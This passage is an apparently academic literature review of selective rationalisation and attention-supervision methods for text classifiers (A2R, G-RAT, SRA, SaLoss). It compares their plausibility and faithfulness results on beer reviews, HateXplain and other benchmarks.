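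Write fₐ and fᵣ for the label distributions that the attention and hard-selection predictors output, and Lₐ and Lᵣ for their cross-entropy losses. The components minimise

hard-selection predictor: Lᵣ + λ JS(fᵣ, fₐ)

generator and attention predictor: Lₐ + λ JS(fᵣ, fₐ)

If the attention predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the hard-selection predictor gives it 0.6, the JS term is 0.06. Yu and colleagues chose JS because its scale and gradients match those of the other terms, and set λ to 1.

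The generator learns from Lₐ and the JS term, and the gradient reaches it only through the attention predictor. Yu and colleagues block the gradient from the hard-selection predictor because it would require a policy gradient, a noisy estimate from sampled masks. The hard-selection predictor can still influence the generator because the JS term compares its output with the attention predictor's. When the selected text and the weighted full text lead to different answers, the generator can lower its loss by changing α to bring the attention predictor's answer closer to the hard-selection predictor's. But this gradient doesn't account for how changing α would change the selection, so it carries no information about which sentences would help the hard-selection predictor.

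After training, A2R discards the attention predictor, which receives the whole input and may depend on sentences with low weights. The remaining predictor receives only the selected text, so its answer can't depend on anything else. Attention therefore helps A2R find a rationale, but users never rely on it as an explanation.

### Tying the scores or penalising their difference

Using the same scores for attention and selection probability avoids several of the problems with ARSJoint's penalty on the scores. The two cannot diverge, their scales always match, and the JS term does not reward certainty for its own sake. But because the design guarantees this agreement, we can't learn anything about the model from it.

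The predictors also receive different information, even though they share the same scores. Suppose A2R selects one sentence out of four. Attention of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and attention of (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) both lead to the first sentence being selected, but in the second case 74% of the attention is on sentences that the hard-selection predictor never receives.

The JS term is supposed to close this gap, but it compares only the predictors' answers. If a review praises the beer's aroma, taste and look, one predictor can rely on the aroma sentence and the other on the taste sentence, and both can give "positive" a probability of 0.9. The JS term is then zero even though the predictors used different evidence.

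### Results on engineered traps and real reviews

Yu and colleagues first built two tests designed to cause interlocking, using BeerAdvocate, a collection of beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate. A review's first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance. It contains the human rationale for aroma in 0.5 per cent of the test reviews, and for palate in 0.2 per cent. In the "skewed" test, they trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs before joint training began. In the "biased" test, they added a comma or full stop to the start of each training review, chosen to match the label 70, 75 or 80 per cent of the time.

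The table gives the mildest and most severe version of each trap. F1 measures the overlap with human rationales, in per cent.

| Trap | RNP: F1 | A2R: F1 | RNP: first sentence selected | A2R: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, skewed, 10 epochs | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma, skewed, 20 epochs | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate, skewed, 10 epochs | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
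| Palate, skewed, 20 epochs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Aroma, biased, 70% | 63.4 | 69.0 | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Aroma, biased, 80% | 3.4 | 53.2 | 99.9% | 29.8% |
| Palate, biased, 70% | 47.3 | 50.1 | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| Palate, biased, 80% | 0.6 | 43.5 | 100.0% | 29.6% |

A2R at least partly escapes most of the traps, which is good evidence that the attention route helps training. Accuracy barely reflects the difference, at 82.0 per cent for RNP and 83.6 per cent for A2R in the last row. Interlocking is primarily a failure to find good evidence. RNP's rationales in that row are poor, but they accurately show the predictor's input, because the predictor received only the first sentence.

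In the palate trap with 20 epochs, A2R failed as badly as RNP. Yu and colleagues repeated it with λ = 0, so that only the attention predictor guided the generator. Under their theory, this version should not interlock, but it selected the first sentence 97.3 per cent of the time. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover. The theorems also do not cover this case, because they assume a predictor that has fully adapted to the current attention, and a badly pretrained one has not.

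Without engineered traps the improvement was smaller, and it depended on the aspect:

| Data | RNP: F1 | A2R: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.9 | 70.0 |
| Beer, palate | 51.0 | 58.0 |
| Film reviews | 24.1 | 34.9 |

The results on the beer reviews fit the interlocking explanation. When trained on aroma or palate, RNP selected the reviewer's overall opinion in more than 20 per cent of the examples during the first seven epochs. Yu and colleagues did not see this for appearance, where A2R had almost no advantage.

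These experiments do not isolate the effect of the JS term, because A2R also adds the attention predictor. Yu and colleagues report that A2R works reasonably well for λ between 0.1 and 2. Raising λ gradually from 0 to 1 gave slightly worse results in almost every setting.

Later comparisons are less favourable to A2R. In *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, Hu and Yu (2024) compiled results, mostly from earlier papers, on three beer and three hotel tasks. A2R has a higher F1 than RNP on four of the six, but trails by 8.1 points on beer palate and 4.0 on hotel location.

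The F1 scores measure plausibility. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) also ran erasure tests on A2R and a plain generator–predictor pair, using film reviews and invasion biology abstracts. In these tests, lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness scores are better.

| Rationale | Films: sufficiency | Films: comprehensiveness | Abstracts: sufficiency | Abstracts: comprehensiveness |
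|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | −0.024 | 0.210 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| A2R | 0.109 | 0.320 | 0.128 | 0.338 |
| Random words | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.194 | 0.191 |

A2R has worse sufficiency on both datasets, and its comprehensiveness is better on one and worse on the other, so these results don't show a general gain in faithfulness. The scores need some caution, because the full text is unlike the training data of a predictor trained on short selections, whereas the usual problem with erasure is that the shortened text is unlike the training data. Brinner and Zarrieß also average over 19 selection sizes, from 5 to 95 per cent of the words, while A2R trains at one preset size.

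### What exclusion guarantees

The main attraction of selective rationalisation is that, unlike attention, it guarantees that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Yu and colleagues call this guarantee certification of exclusion.

The guarantee covers the predictor's input but not the generator's choice, which is based on the whole text and can itself carry information. For the vitamin D abstract, a generator might select sentence 3, which reports the finding, whenever sentence 2 contains "randomised", and otherwise select the background sentence. The predictor could then learn to answer "supports" whenever it receives a finding. The guarantee still holds because sentence 2 never reaches the predictor, yet the word "randomised" has determined the verdict.

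Hu and Yu describe a starker case, in which the generator selects the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. To test systems against such a code, they pretrained the generator to signal the label by whether it selected the first word. On palate, with a signal that was right about 60 per cent of the time, their version of RNP reached an accuracy of 85.9 per cent, but its selections had an F1 of 0.2. They did not test A2R, but its objective does not prevent such a code, since its generator also reads the whole text before scoring it.

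Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that these codes can arise even in clean data. They trained a generator to select about 10 per cent of each review, with no reward for choosing useful words, and then trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little ordinary evidence of sentiment. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the fragments.

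Their second test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to select text from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label, and it succeeded very often against RNP. They then trained the predictor to be undecided about the attacker's selections, which lowered the attacker's success rate to around 50 per cent. This training raised RNP's F1 in all nine beer settings, by up to 9 points.

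### What later systems kept and rejected

Hu and Yu's own system, G-RAT, keeps the JS term between two predictions but drops the shared scores. A separate guidance module reads the full text, adds random noise to its attention scores and predicts the label. A cross-entropy penalty then pulls the generator's selection probabilities towards the noisy attention. The noise is meant to make positional codes unreliable.

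Before applying the penalty, G-RAT divides each attention weight by the average weight and caps the result at 1. Attention of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (1, 1, 0.4, 0.4), so two evidence sentences can both have a target of 1, which ARSJoint's loss does not allow. The generator and its predictor do not update the guidance module, so the coupling is also one-way. During training, the JS term gradually replaces the attention penalty.

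Hu and Yu removed each term in turn, which gives the clearest evidence on what a JS term between predictions adds:

| Task | Full G-RAT: F1 | Without JS term | Without attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 84.0 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Beer, aroma | 76.6 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Beer, palate | 65.2 | 64.4 | 60.2 |
| Hotel, location | 57.6 | 55.8 | 50.2 |
| Hotel, service | 46.3 | 44.6 | 40.1 |
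| Hotel, cleanliness | 39.2 | 38.2 | 35.5 |

Both terms help on every task, and the penalty on the scores matters more on five of the six. G-RAT is also less prone than RNP to the first-word code. On palate its F1 was 61.5, compared with 0.2 for RNP, but it fell to 1.1 when the pretrained signal was correct about 75 per cent of the time.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps full-text predictions during training but compares the two losses instead of the two label distributions. This penalises the model when the rationale predicts the label worse than the full text does, and rewards it when the rationale predicts better. The system also discards irrelevant words in BERT's middle layers, because the final layers make the word vectors too similar for a generator to distinguish. With BERT and about 10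 per cent of the words selected, its F1 on the three beer aspects was 56.8, 64.0 and 50.2, compared with 34.3, 41.2 and 34.6 for A2R. Removing the full-text terms lowered its scores by only 1.8 to 4.5 points, so most of its lead over A2R came from other differences.

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R reduces interlocking without eliminating it, and that λ needs tuning. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, extend the interlocking criticism to G-RAT and abandon coupling altogether. They create a population of generators, train a new predictor for each while the generator stays fixed, and then recombine and randomly alter the best generators. Because each predictor is new, a generator cannot be trapped by what an earlier predictor learned. On short social media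 posts, F1 for the selected words was 42.6, compared with 36.2 for G-RAT, but classification F1 was lower, at 69.7 compared with 73.9. A run took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for the other systems.

Ruggeri and Signorelli refused to use the beer and hotel reviews that much of this literature relies on. They found that the training and test data overlapped, the test sets were small and each text had only one annotator. Differences of a few points on these benchmarks, including some of A2R's, are therefore uncertain.

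Brinner and Zarrieß reject training the predictor on rationales. Their single model learns to classify the full text and also scores each word. It is then run on versions of the text with the high-scoring words kept or removed. Training uses the results to adjust the scores, but not to teach the classifier to handle these altered texts. On film reviews, the model had a comprehensiveness of 0.851, against 0.320 for A2R, and a sufficiency of −0.029. Because the classifier always uses the full text, this method can't guarantee that words outside the rationale have no effect on the prediction.

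*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate generator and predictor but changes the generator's objective. Once the generator has found most of a rationale, adding the remaining words barely improves the prediction, so the label loss does little to encourage their selection. Liu, Deng and colleagues instead reward selections that produce a large internal vector in the predictor, reasoning that networks respond weakly to input they have not learnt to use.

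In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) also use coupling, but between two separate models. A small student learns from a larger teacher through two one-way KL terms, one for the selection probabilities and one for the predicted labels. With 10 per cent of the words selected, a small BERT's accuracy on film reviews rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent. Dai and Goebel do not measure agreement with human annotators, because a faithful rationale may expose a bias that no annotator would mark. They warn that a generator and predictor can still develop a hidden code, and expect a validated teacher to make this harder for the student. Whether it does depends on how well the teacher was validated, because a student trained to match the teacher's selections could also learn any code they contain.

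## SRA and its successors: training attention on human rationales

Unlike ARSJoint's coupling loss, a loss that compares attention with a fixed human rationale can change only the attention. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), a hate speech classifier from 2025, made one part of BERT's attention agree with annotators far more often, but there is much weaker evidence that this attention explains the model's decisions better. SRA and its successors learn from human rationales, so they provide only indirect evidence about predicted ones.

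### Targets from several annotators

The method began with *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post, and the average post has 23.

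To turn these marks into a target, Mathew and colleagues average them word by word and apply a softmax. Suppose all three workers mark the third word of a five-word post and one also marks the fourth. The averages are (0, 0, 1, 0.33, 0), and an ordinary softmax gives (0.14, 0.14, 0.38, 0.20, 0.14), which only weakly favours the marked words. Dividing the averages by a temperature of 0.2 first gives (0.01, 0.01, 0.95, 0.03, 0.01). They tune the temperature on validation data. For normal posts, the target is uniform attention.

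The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the attention, with a weight of 100. BERT adds a classification token to each text and predicts the label from that token's final vector, so the loss applies to the last layer's attention from this token to the words. The table shows each score without and then with the attention loss. Token F1 measures the word-by-word overlap between the human rationale and the explanation, which is always the five highest-scoring words.

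| Model | Explanation | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

In the recurrent model, the attention's token F1 rose by 0.137 but LIME's by only 0.021. LIME measures how the output responds when words change, so training may have changed the attention more than the basis of the decision. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz examine this possibility with other attribution methods. BERT's attention got worse on all three measures, even though it was trained to match the human marks. Mathew and colleagues chose the weight of 100 for its classification performance, not for its explanations. They report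 that raising the weight improved plausibility and sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness.

### One head and a squared error

SRA, which Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervises a much smaller part of BERT. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads that compute separate attention weights. SRA supervises only one of these 144 heads, head 7 of layer 8. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so three more layers process the text before the classifier makes its prediction.

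The target is a mask r, in which rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale marked word i, and 0 otherwise. Write αᵢ for the classification token's attention to word i in that head, rescaled to sum to 1 over the n words. The losses are

L_align = (1/n) Σᵢ (αᵢ − rᵢ)²

L = L_label + w L_align

Eilertsen and colleagues set the weight w to 10 in their main experiments. They leave out the alignment term for normal posts, so attention on those posts has no target.

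The mask sums to the number of marked words, k, while attention sums to 1, so the loss cannot reach zero unless k is 1. This matters less than it did for ARSJoint. Writing A for the total attention on marked words and expanding the square gives

n L_align = Σᵢ αᵢ² − 2A + k

The last term is constant. The second rewards attention on marked words. The first penalises attention that concentrates on a few words, whereas ARSJoint's formula rewards concentration. For a 23-word post with five marked words, the loss is 0.200 if attention is uniform, 0.174 if it is all on one marked word, and 0.139, the minimum, if the five marked words share it equally.

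Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, found that directly supervising the attention weights of their recurrent models did not work in practice. They noted the same mismatch between binary marks and weights that sum to 1. They instead passed each word's score through a sigmoid and trained the results to overlap with the human marks, while the model continued to use softmax attention. After early tests on models like BERT, they also had little hope of finding a single head with plausible attention.

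SRA did not need to find a particular head to supervise. When Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the 12 heads in layer 8 in turn, IoU F1 was always between 0.528 and 0.551. (IoU is the number of words that two rationales share divided by the number that either contains, and IoU F1 counts a predicted rationale as a match if this exceeds 0.5.) Supervising the average attention in any layer from 6 to 11 gave similar results. They present this as robustness. It also means that the location of the plausible attention is little evidence of where the model makes its decision, since training could create it in any of these heads or layers.

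### The weight sweep

Eilertsen and colleagues trained the English model with 11 different weights. The table includes five of them, with macro F1 as the classification score.

| Weight w | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Token precision | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.265 | 0.122 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.397 | 0.831 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.503 | 0.919 | 0.619 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.938 | 0.648 |
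| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.942 | 0.678 |

This is strong evidence that the loss makes attention more plausible. Over two-thirds of the gain in IoU F1 came with a weight of only 0.05. At that weight, moving from uniform to ideal attention on the 23-word post lowers the total loss by 0.003, while guessing evenly among the three labels gives a label loss of 1.10. Such a small reduction could change the head's attention only if the change barely increased the label loss. Apparently, either the classifier did not need this head to attend anywhere in particular, or the rest of the network could easily compensate. Either would explain why macro F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 across the sweep, with no clear trend.

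The size of the gain depends partly on the baseline. Before supervision, the chosen head's IoU F1 was 0.019, whereas the unsupervised BERT attention that Mathew and colleagues measured scored 0.130. SRA's main result, an IoU F1 of 0.539 averaged over five random seeds, is 2.4 times that of the best earlier system, the recurrent model with supervised attention. However, SRA scores lower on AUPRC, which measures how well attention ranks marked words above unmarked ones across all cut-offs. Its AUPRC is 0.753, compared with 0.778 for unsupervised BERT attention and 0.841 for the supervised recurrent model. SRA's lead on IoU F1 may therefore come partly from how sharply its attention separates the selected words from the rest.

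Classification accuracy was 0.696, close to the 0.690 of ordinary BERT. The best system in the comparison reached 0.704. It first trains BERT to fill in hidden parts of human rationales and then to predict labels.

One test post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. SRA's attention moved to the words that annotators had marked, and the probability it gave the correct label, "hate speech", rose from 7 to 39 per cent. But it still classified the post as "offensive", so a user would have seen a convincing explanation for a wrong classification.

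The fairness results show why a baseline from the same experiment matters. One measure tests how well a model separates toxic posts that mention groups such as women or Muslims from normal posts that do not. SRA scored 0.835, against 0.763 for BERT with Mathew and colleagues' attention loss, and Eilertsen and colleagues credit rationale supervision. But in their sweep, the score was already 0.817 without supervision and only 0.820 at a weight of 100. Similarly, when all the posts mention a targeted group, SRA is worse than ordinary BERT at telling toxic from normal ones (0.714 against 0.762), but supervision did not cause this, because the score was 0.717 without it. On Portuguese posts, however, this second score fell from 0.920 at a weight of 0.05 to 0.869 at a weight of 20.

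### Better sufficiency, little change in comprehensiveness

SRA's attention has a comprehensiveness of 0.417 on HateXplain, lower than all four BERT scores in the first table, including the 0.447 of unsupervised attention. LIME reached 0.500 on the BERT model that Mathew and colleagues trained with human rationales. SRA's sufficiency is −0.013, better than all four BERT results.

The gap was wider on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. SRA's comprehensiveness there was 0.454, against 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP (a method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words), both applied to the same kind of pretrained model. LIME and SHAP have an advantage because they remove words and observe the output, which is nearly how comprehensiveness is measured. SRA may also score lower because it selects fewer words. Its token precision of 0.94 and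 recall of 0.58 in English imply that it highlights fewer words than the annotators did, and removing fewer words usually changes a prediction less.

Eilertsen and colleagues give no erasure scores for a weight of zero, so their results do not isolate the effect of supervision on faithfulness. Two papers from 2026 do include an unsupervised version. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) applies SRA's squared error to the words that annotators marked as evidence of a moral category, such as harm or cheating. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (Vargas, Valem and colleagues, 2026) uses KL(rationale‖attention), with a weight of 0.05, to train a system that retrieves passages from clinical trial reports. Its erasure tests measure the similarity between query and passage instead of a label's probability. The table shows the scores without and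 then with supervision.

| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, moral rationales | 0.173 → 0.153 | 0.066 → 0.043 |
| Moral category, moral rationales | 0.845 → 0.906 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Retrieval of trial evidence | 0.106 → 0.111 | 0.207 → 0.094 |

Supervision clearly improved sufficiency on two of the three tasks, but comprehensiveness fell or barely changed there. When a text contains redundant evidence, sufficiency can improve without a gain in comprehensiveness. If a post has three slurs and the attention highlights one, that word alone may be enough for the label, but deleting it leaves the other two. For hate speech, the moral-rationale study interprets the drop in comprehensiveness as a sign of more concise explanations, but it also means that the highlighted words mattered less to the prediction.

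Sufficiency can also improve without any change in how the classifier works. Annotators tend to mark the most telling words, and a classifier trained without attention supervision would probably remain confident when given only those words. Attention trained to highlight them would therefore score better even if the model made its decisions as before. Testing the supervised model's highlighted words on the classifier trained without attention supervision would help to distinguish a change in the explanation from a change in the model.

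In the hate speech task, the moral rationales also justify a different judgement from the one the classifier makes. Token F1 still rose from 0.846 to 0.896, and macro F1 from 0.903 to 0.911. The unsupervised last-layer attention in this experiment was already highly plausible, whereas the unsupervised head in the same type of model had a token F1 of zero in SRA's Portuguese experiment. The two studies used different rationales, but the contrast suggests that the apparent benefit depends heavily on which attention researchers start from.

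The retrieval system's sufficiency improved, but it placed relevant passages first less often, with recall for the top result falling from 0.202 to 0.175. Plausibility hardly changed, with token F1 going from 0.524 to 0.528. A possible reason is that the printed formula applies a second softmax to attention weights that already sum to 1. In a passage of 128 tokens, even a token with all the attention would then get a share of only about 2 per cent, so the weights used in the loss could never come close to a target that favours a few words.

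### Hard and soft targets

SRA's majority mask keeps only the words that most annotators marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares it with a union mask, which keeps every word that at least one annotator marked, and with soft targets, which weight each word by how many annotators marked it. The table gives the results for SRA.

| Target and loss | English: token F1 | AUPRC | Compreh. | Suff. | Portuguese: token F1 | AUPRC | Compreh. | Suff. |
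|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, squared error | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Union, squared error | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | −0.031 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.332 | 0.012 | 0.322 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.289 |
| Soft, KL(rationale‖attention) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | −0.033 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

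The paper concludes that softer targets generally help. For SRA, the soft target with KL divergence scores best on plausibility in English, but the majority mask scores best on every measure in Portuguese. The Portuguese annotators agreed with each other more, so a soft target had less variation to preserve.

The comparison has several confounds. The majority rows repeat Eilertsen and colleagues' published scores, which are averages over five seeds, while the new runs used one fixed seed. The soft versions also changed the label loss to match the spread of annotators' labels. And the best English runs averaged attention from every token in the post, instead of using only the classification token's.

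The two soft losses, cross-entropy and KL(rationale‖attention), have the same gradient when the target is fixed, so they should have produced nearly the same model. But token F1 was 0.681 with KL and 0.474 with cross-entropy in English, and 0.655 and 0.322 in Portuguese. The paper computes KL with base-2 logarithms, which makes both the label loss and the rationale loss 1.44 times as steep, but the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels out such a rescaling. Something other than the choice of loss must have differed, perhaps how the code normalised the rationales. Until someone finds the cause, smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of which loss is better.

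The experiments also included the reverse direction, KL(attention‖rationale), but the paper reports only the best configurations, and none of them uses it. The reverse direction presumably did worse, but without its scores the paper does not settle whether direction matters. For the same reason, the paper gives no score for SRA with soft targets and squared error. The closest comparison comes from the system that fills in hidden rationales. With soft targets, its attention had a token F1 of 0.552 when trained with KL and 0.373 with squared error.

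Human rationales pose a problem for the reverse direction, KL(attention‖rationale). Most words in a post are unmarked, so their target is exactly zero, while softmax attention is always above zero. The divergence is therefore infinite for any post with an unmarked word. Replacing the zeros with a small constant avoids this, but the loss then depends on the constant. An unmarked word with attention of 0.1 adds 0.69 to the loss if the constant is 0.0001, and 2.07 if it is 10⁻¹⁰. HateXplain's softmax targets avoid exact zeros, as would the outputs of a rationale predictor, so an experiment with either would be a cleaner test of direction.

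The paper also uses randomly sampled words as a target. In English, this target gave SRA the highest IoU F1 of all, 0.557, although the description is unclear about which words could be sampled. Herrewijnen and colleagues test more directly whether random tokens work as well as human rationales.

### Disagreement among annotators

Human rationales are a reliable fixed target only to the extent that annotators agree on them. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.49 for the English rationales and 0.62 for the Portuguese ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average overlap between annotators' rationales, measured by IoU, is 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. The typical pair of English annotators would therefore fall short of the 0.5 threshold used to decide whether SRA's attention counts as a match.

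One English post attacks people who favour illegal immigration and refugees. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it offensive. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", but only the third marked "idiot". The majority mask also includes "liberal", which the third annotator and one of the others marked. The mask is meant to justify the label "hate speech", but it would not include "liberal" without the vote of the annotator who rejected that label. Two versions of SRA gave different explanations for the post, each plausible to some readers. The version trained on majority masks highlighted exactly the mask's six words and predicted "hate speech". The version trained on soft targets highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked and predicted "offensive".

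The instructions given to annotators also affect the rationales that attention is trained to match. Nguyen and colleagues found that supervising attention lowered classification performance on e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They attribute this to the annotation instructions, which led people not to mark words that appear in both sentences. A model may well need those words to work out how the sentences relate, in which case matching the annotations would direct attention away from them.

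People also disagree about finished explanations. In the same 2026 paper on disagreement, five people rated 40 of the soft-target model's explanations, and their agreement was low. For a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The raters also scored faithfulness by judging whether the highlighted words had probably influenced the model, although they could not observe that influence.

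Eilertsen and colleagues suspected that some of SRA's apparent errors were errors in HateXplain's labels. Two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts where SRA disagreed with the label, and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Removing those posts raised macro F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. But the researchers had reviewed only posts counted as SRA errors, so removing any of them was bound to raise its accuracy. A fairer check would have included posts where SRA and the label agreed, and hidden SRA's predictions from the reviewers.

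## Training attention for faithfulness without human rationales

Two approaches that predate SRA provide more favourable evidence of faithfulness without using human rationales. SaLoss, from 2021, pulls attention towards keyword scores. A 2020 approach keeps the vector at each position close to the word there, without constraining the attention weights. Neither uses a predicted rationale, so any implications for ARSJoint are inferred.

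### Attention trained towards keyword scores

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, took the target for SaLoss from TextRank, a keyword extractor that uses no labels. TextRank treats each token in a text as a node and links tokens that occur within a window of four words. A token's score depends on the scores of the tokens linked to it:

σᵢ = (1 − d) + d Σⱼ σⱼ / |Out(j)|

Here j runs over the tokens linked to i, |Out(j)| is the number of links that j has, and d is 0.85. Tokens that occur near many well-connected tokens score highly. After scaling the scores to sum to 1, Chrysostomou and Aletras train the classifier on

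L = L_label + λ KL(α‖σ)

where α is the last layer's attention from the classification token, averaged over the heads. Every score is at least 0.15 before scaling, so the divergence stays finite, unlike KL(attention‖rationale) with a human mask that contains zeros.

To test faithfulness, they deleted words from the input in order of importance, 5 per cent of the text at a time, until the predicted label changed. With a good explanation, the label should change after few deletions. They used BERT or a closely related model on film reviews (SST), news articles (AG News), clinical trial abstracts (Evidence Inference), questions about a passage (MultiRC) and tweets (SemEval). The table shows the average fraction of the text deleted, without and then with SaLoss. The last two columns show results for gradient methods.

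| Dataset | Random order | Attention | Attention × its gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.61 |
| AG News | 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.57 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.51 | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.38 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 0.44 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
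| SemEval | 0.54 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.45 |

SaLoss improved 19 of the 20 scores, and classification F1 never fell by more than 0.02. On the trial abstracts, attention needed about 40 fewer deletions per text. This is better evidence of faithfulness than any result for SRA, because deleting a highly attended word would do little if its position mostly held information from other words.

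The one failure, attention on AG News, is large. The successes may also have another explanation, since a model that changes its answer more readily after *any* deletion would improve every column without giving better explanations. Deleting words in random order from both models' inputs would test this, but Chrysostomou and Aletras report only one set of random-order scores, apparently for the model without SaLoss. On SST and MultiRC, attention improved at least twice as much as either gradient method, which a greater sensitivity to deletion would not easily explain. On SemEval, all three improved by about the same amount.

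They also chose λ from three values by its deletion score on development data. This is a reasonable way to tune the method, but the baseline had no equivalent setting to tune for faithfulness. The chosen values were tiny (0.001 or 0.0001). If all the attention in an 18-word SST review went to one word of average salience, the weighted penalty would be 0.001 × ln 18, or about 0.003, compared with a label loss of 0.69 for guessing between two classes. It is surprising that such a small term would change what the classifier relies on, and with three training runs per model, some of the effect could be due to chance.

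The choice of target mattered. When Chrysostomou and Aletras replaced TextRank with χ² scores, which usually measure how strongly a word is associated with a label, attention did worse than with no extra loss on three of the five datasets. On AG News it needed 0.67 of the text, no better than random order. TextRank doesn't use the label, so its advantage can't come from identifying which words are evidence for it. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that TextRank helps because it scores words within each text, not across the whole dataset.

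In a second test, they trained a new classifier on only the words that received the most attention, usually 20 per cent of the text. Its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on SST and from 0.48 to 0.53 on SemEval when the attention came from a SaLoss model, and hardly changed on the other three datasets. A uniform target gave 0.82 and 0.43, so regularisation alone does not explain the gain. But this test measures only whether the selected words are informative, because a new classifier could learn from words that the original model ignored.

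### What the vector at a position contains

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected SaLoss to reduce the mixing of information between words, though they did not measure it. Mixing matters because attention weights apply to vectors that the encoder has already computed from the whole text. In a simple classifier with a linear output layer, the score for a label is

W(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

so each position contributes its own score, Whᵢ + b, multiplied by its attention weight. Take a ten-word review in which "great" is the only sign of sentiment, and suppose that attention gives it half the weight. If the encoder keeps the words separate, "great" might score 4 and every other word 0. The total is 2, a probability of 0.88 for "positive". Uniform attention would lower the total to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. If the encoder has instead spread the sentiment over the whole review, every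 position might score 2. The total is then 2 whatever the attention weights are, and a high weight on "great" reveals nothing about the role of that word.

Recurrent networks come close to the second case. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) moved all the attention to one word at a time and recorded the probability of the predicted label. In an ordinary model, nearly every word of one SST review, including words with no sentiment, gave about the same probability as the full review. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the same problem with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean vector of the text. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

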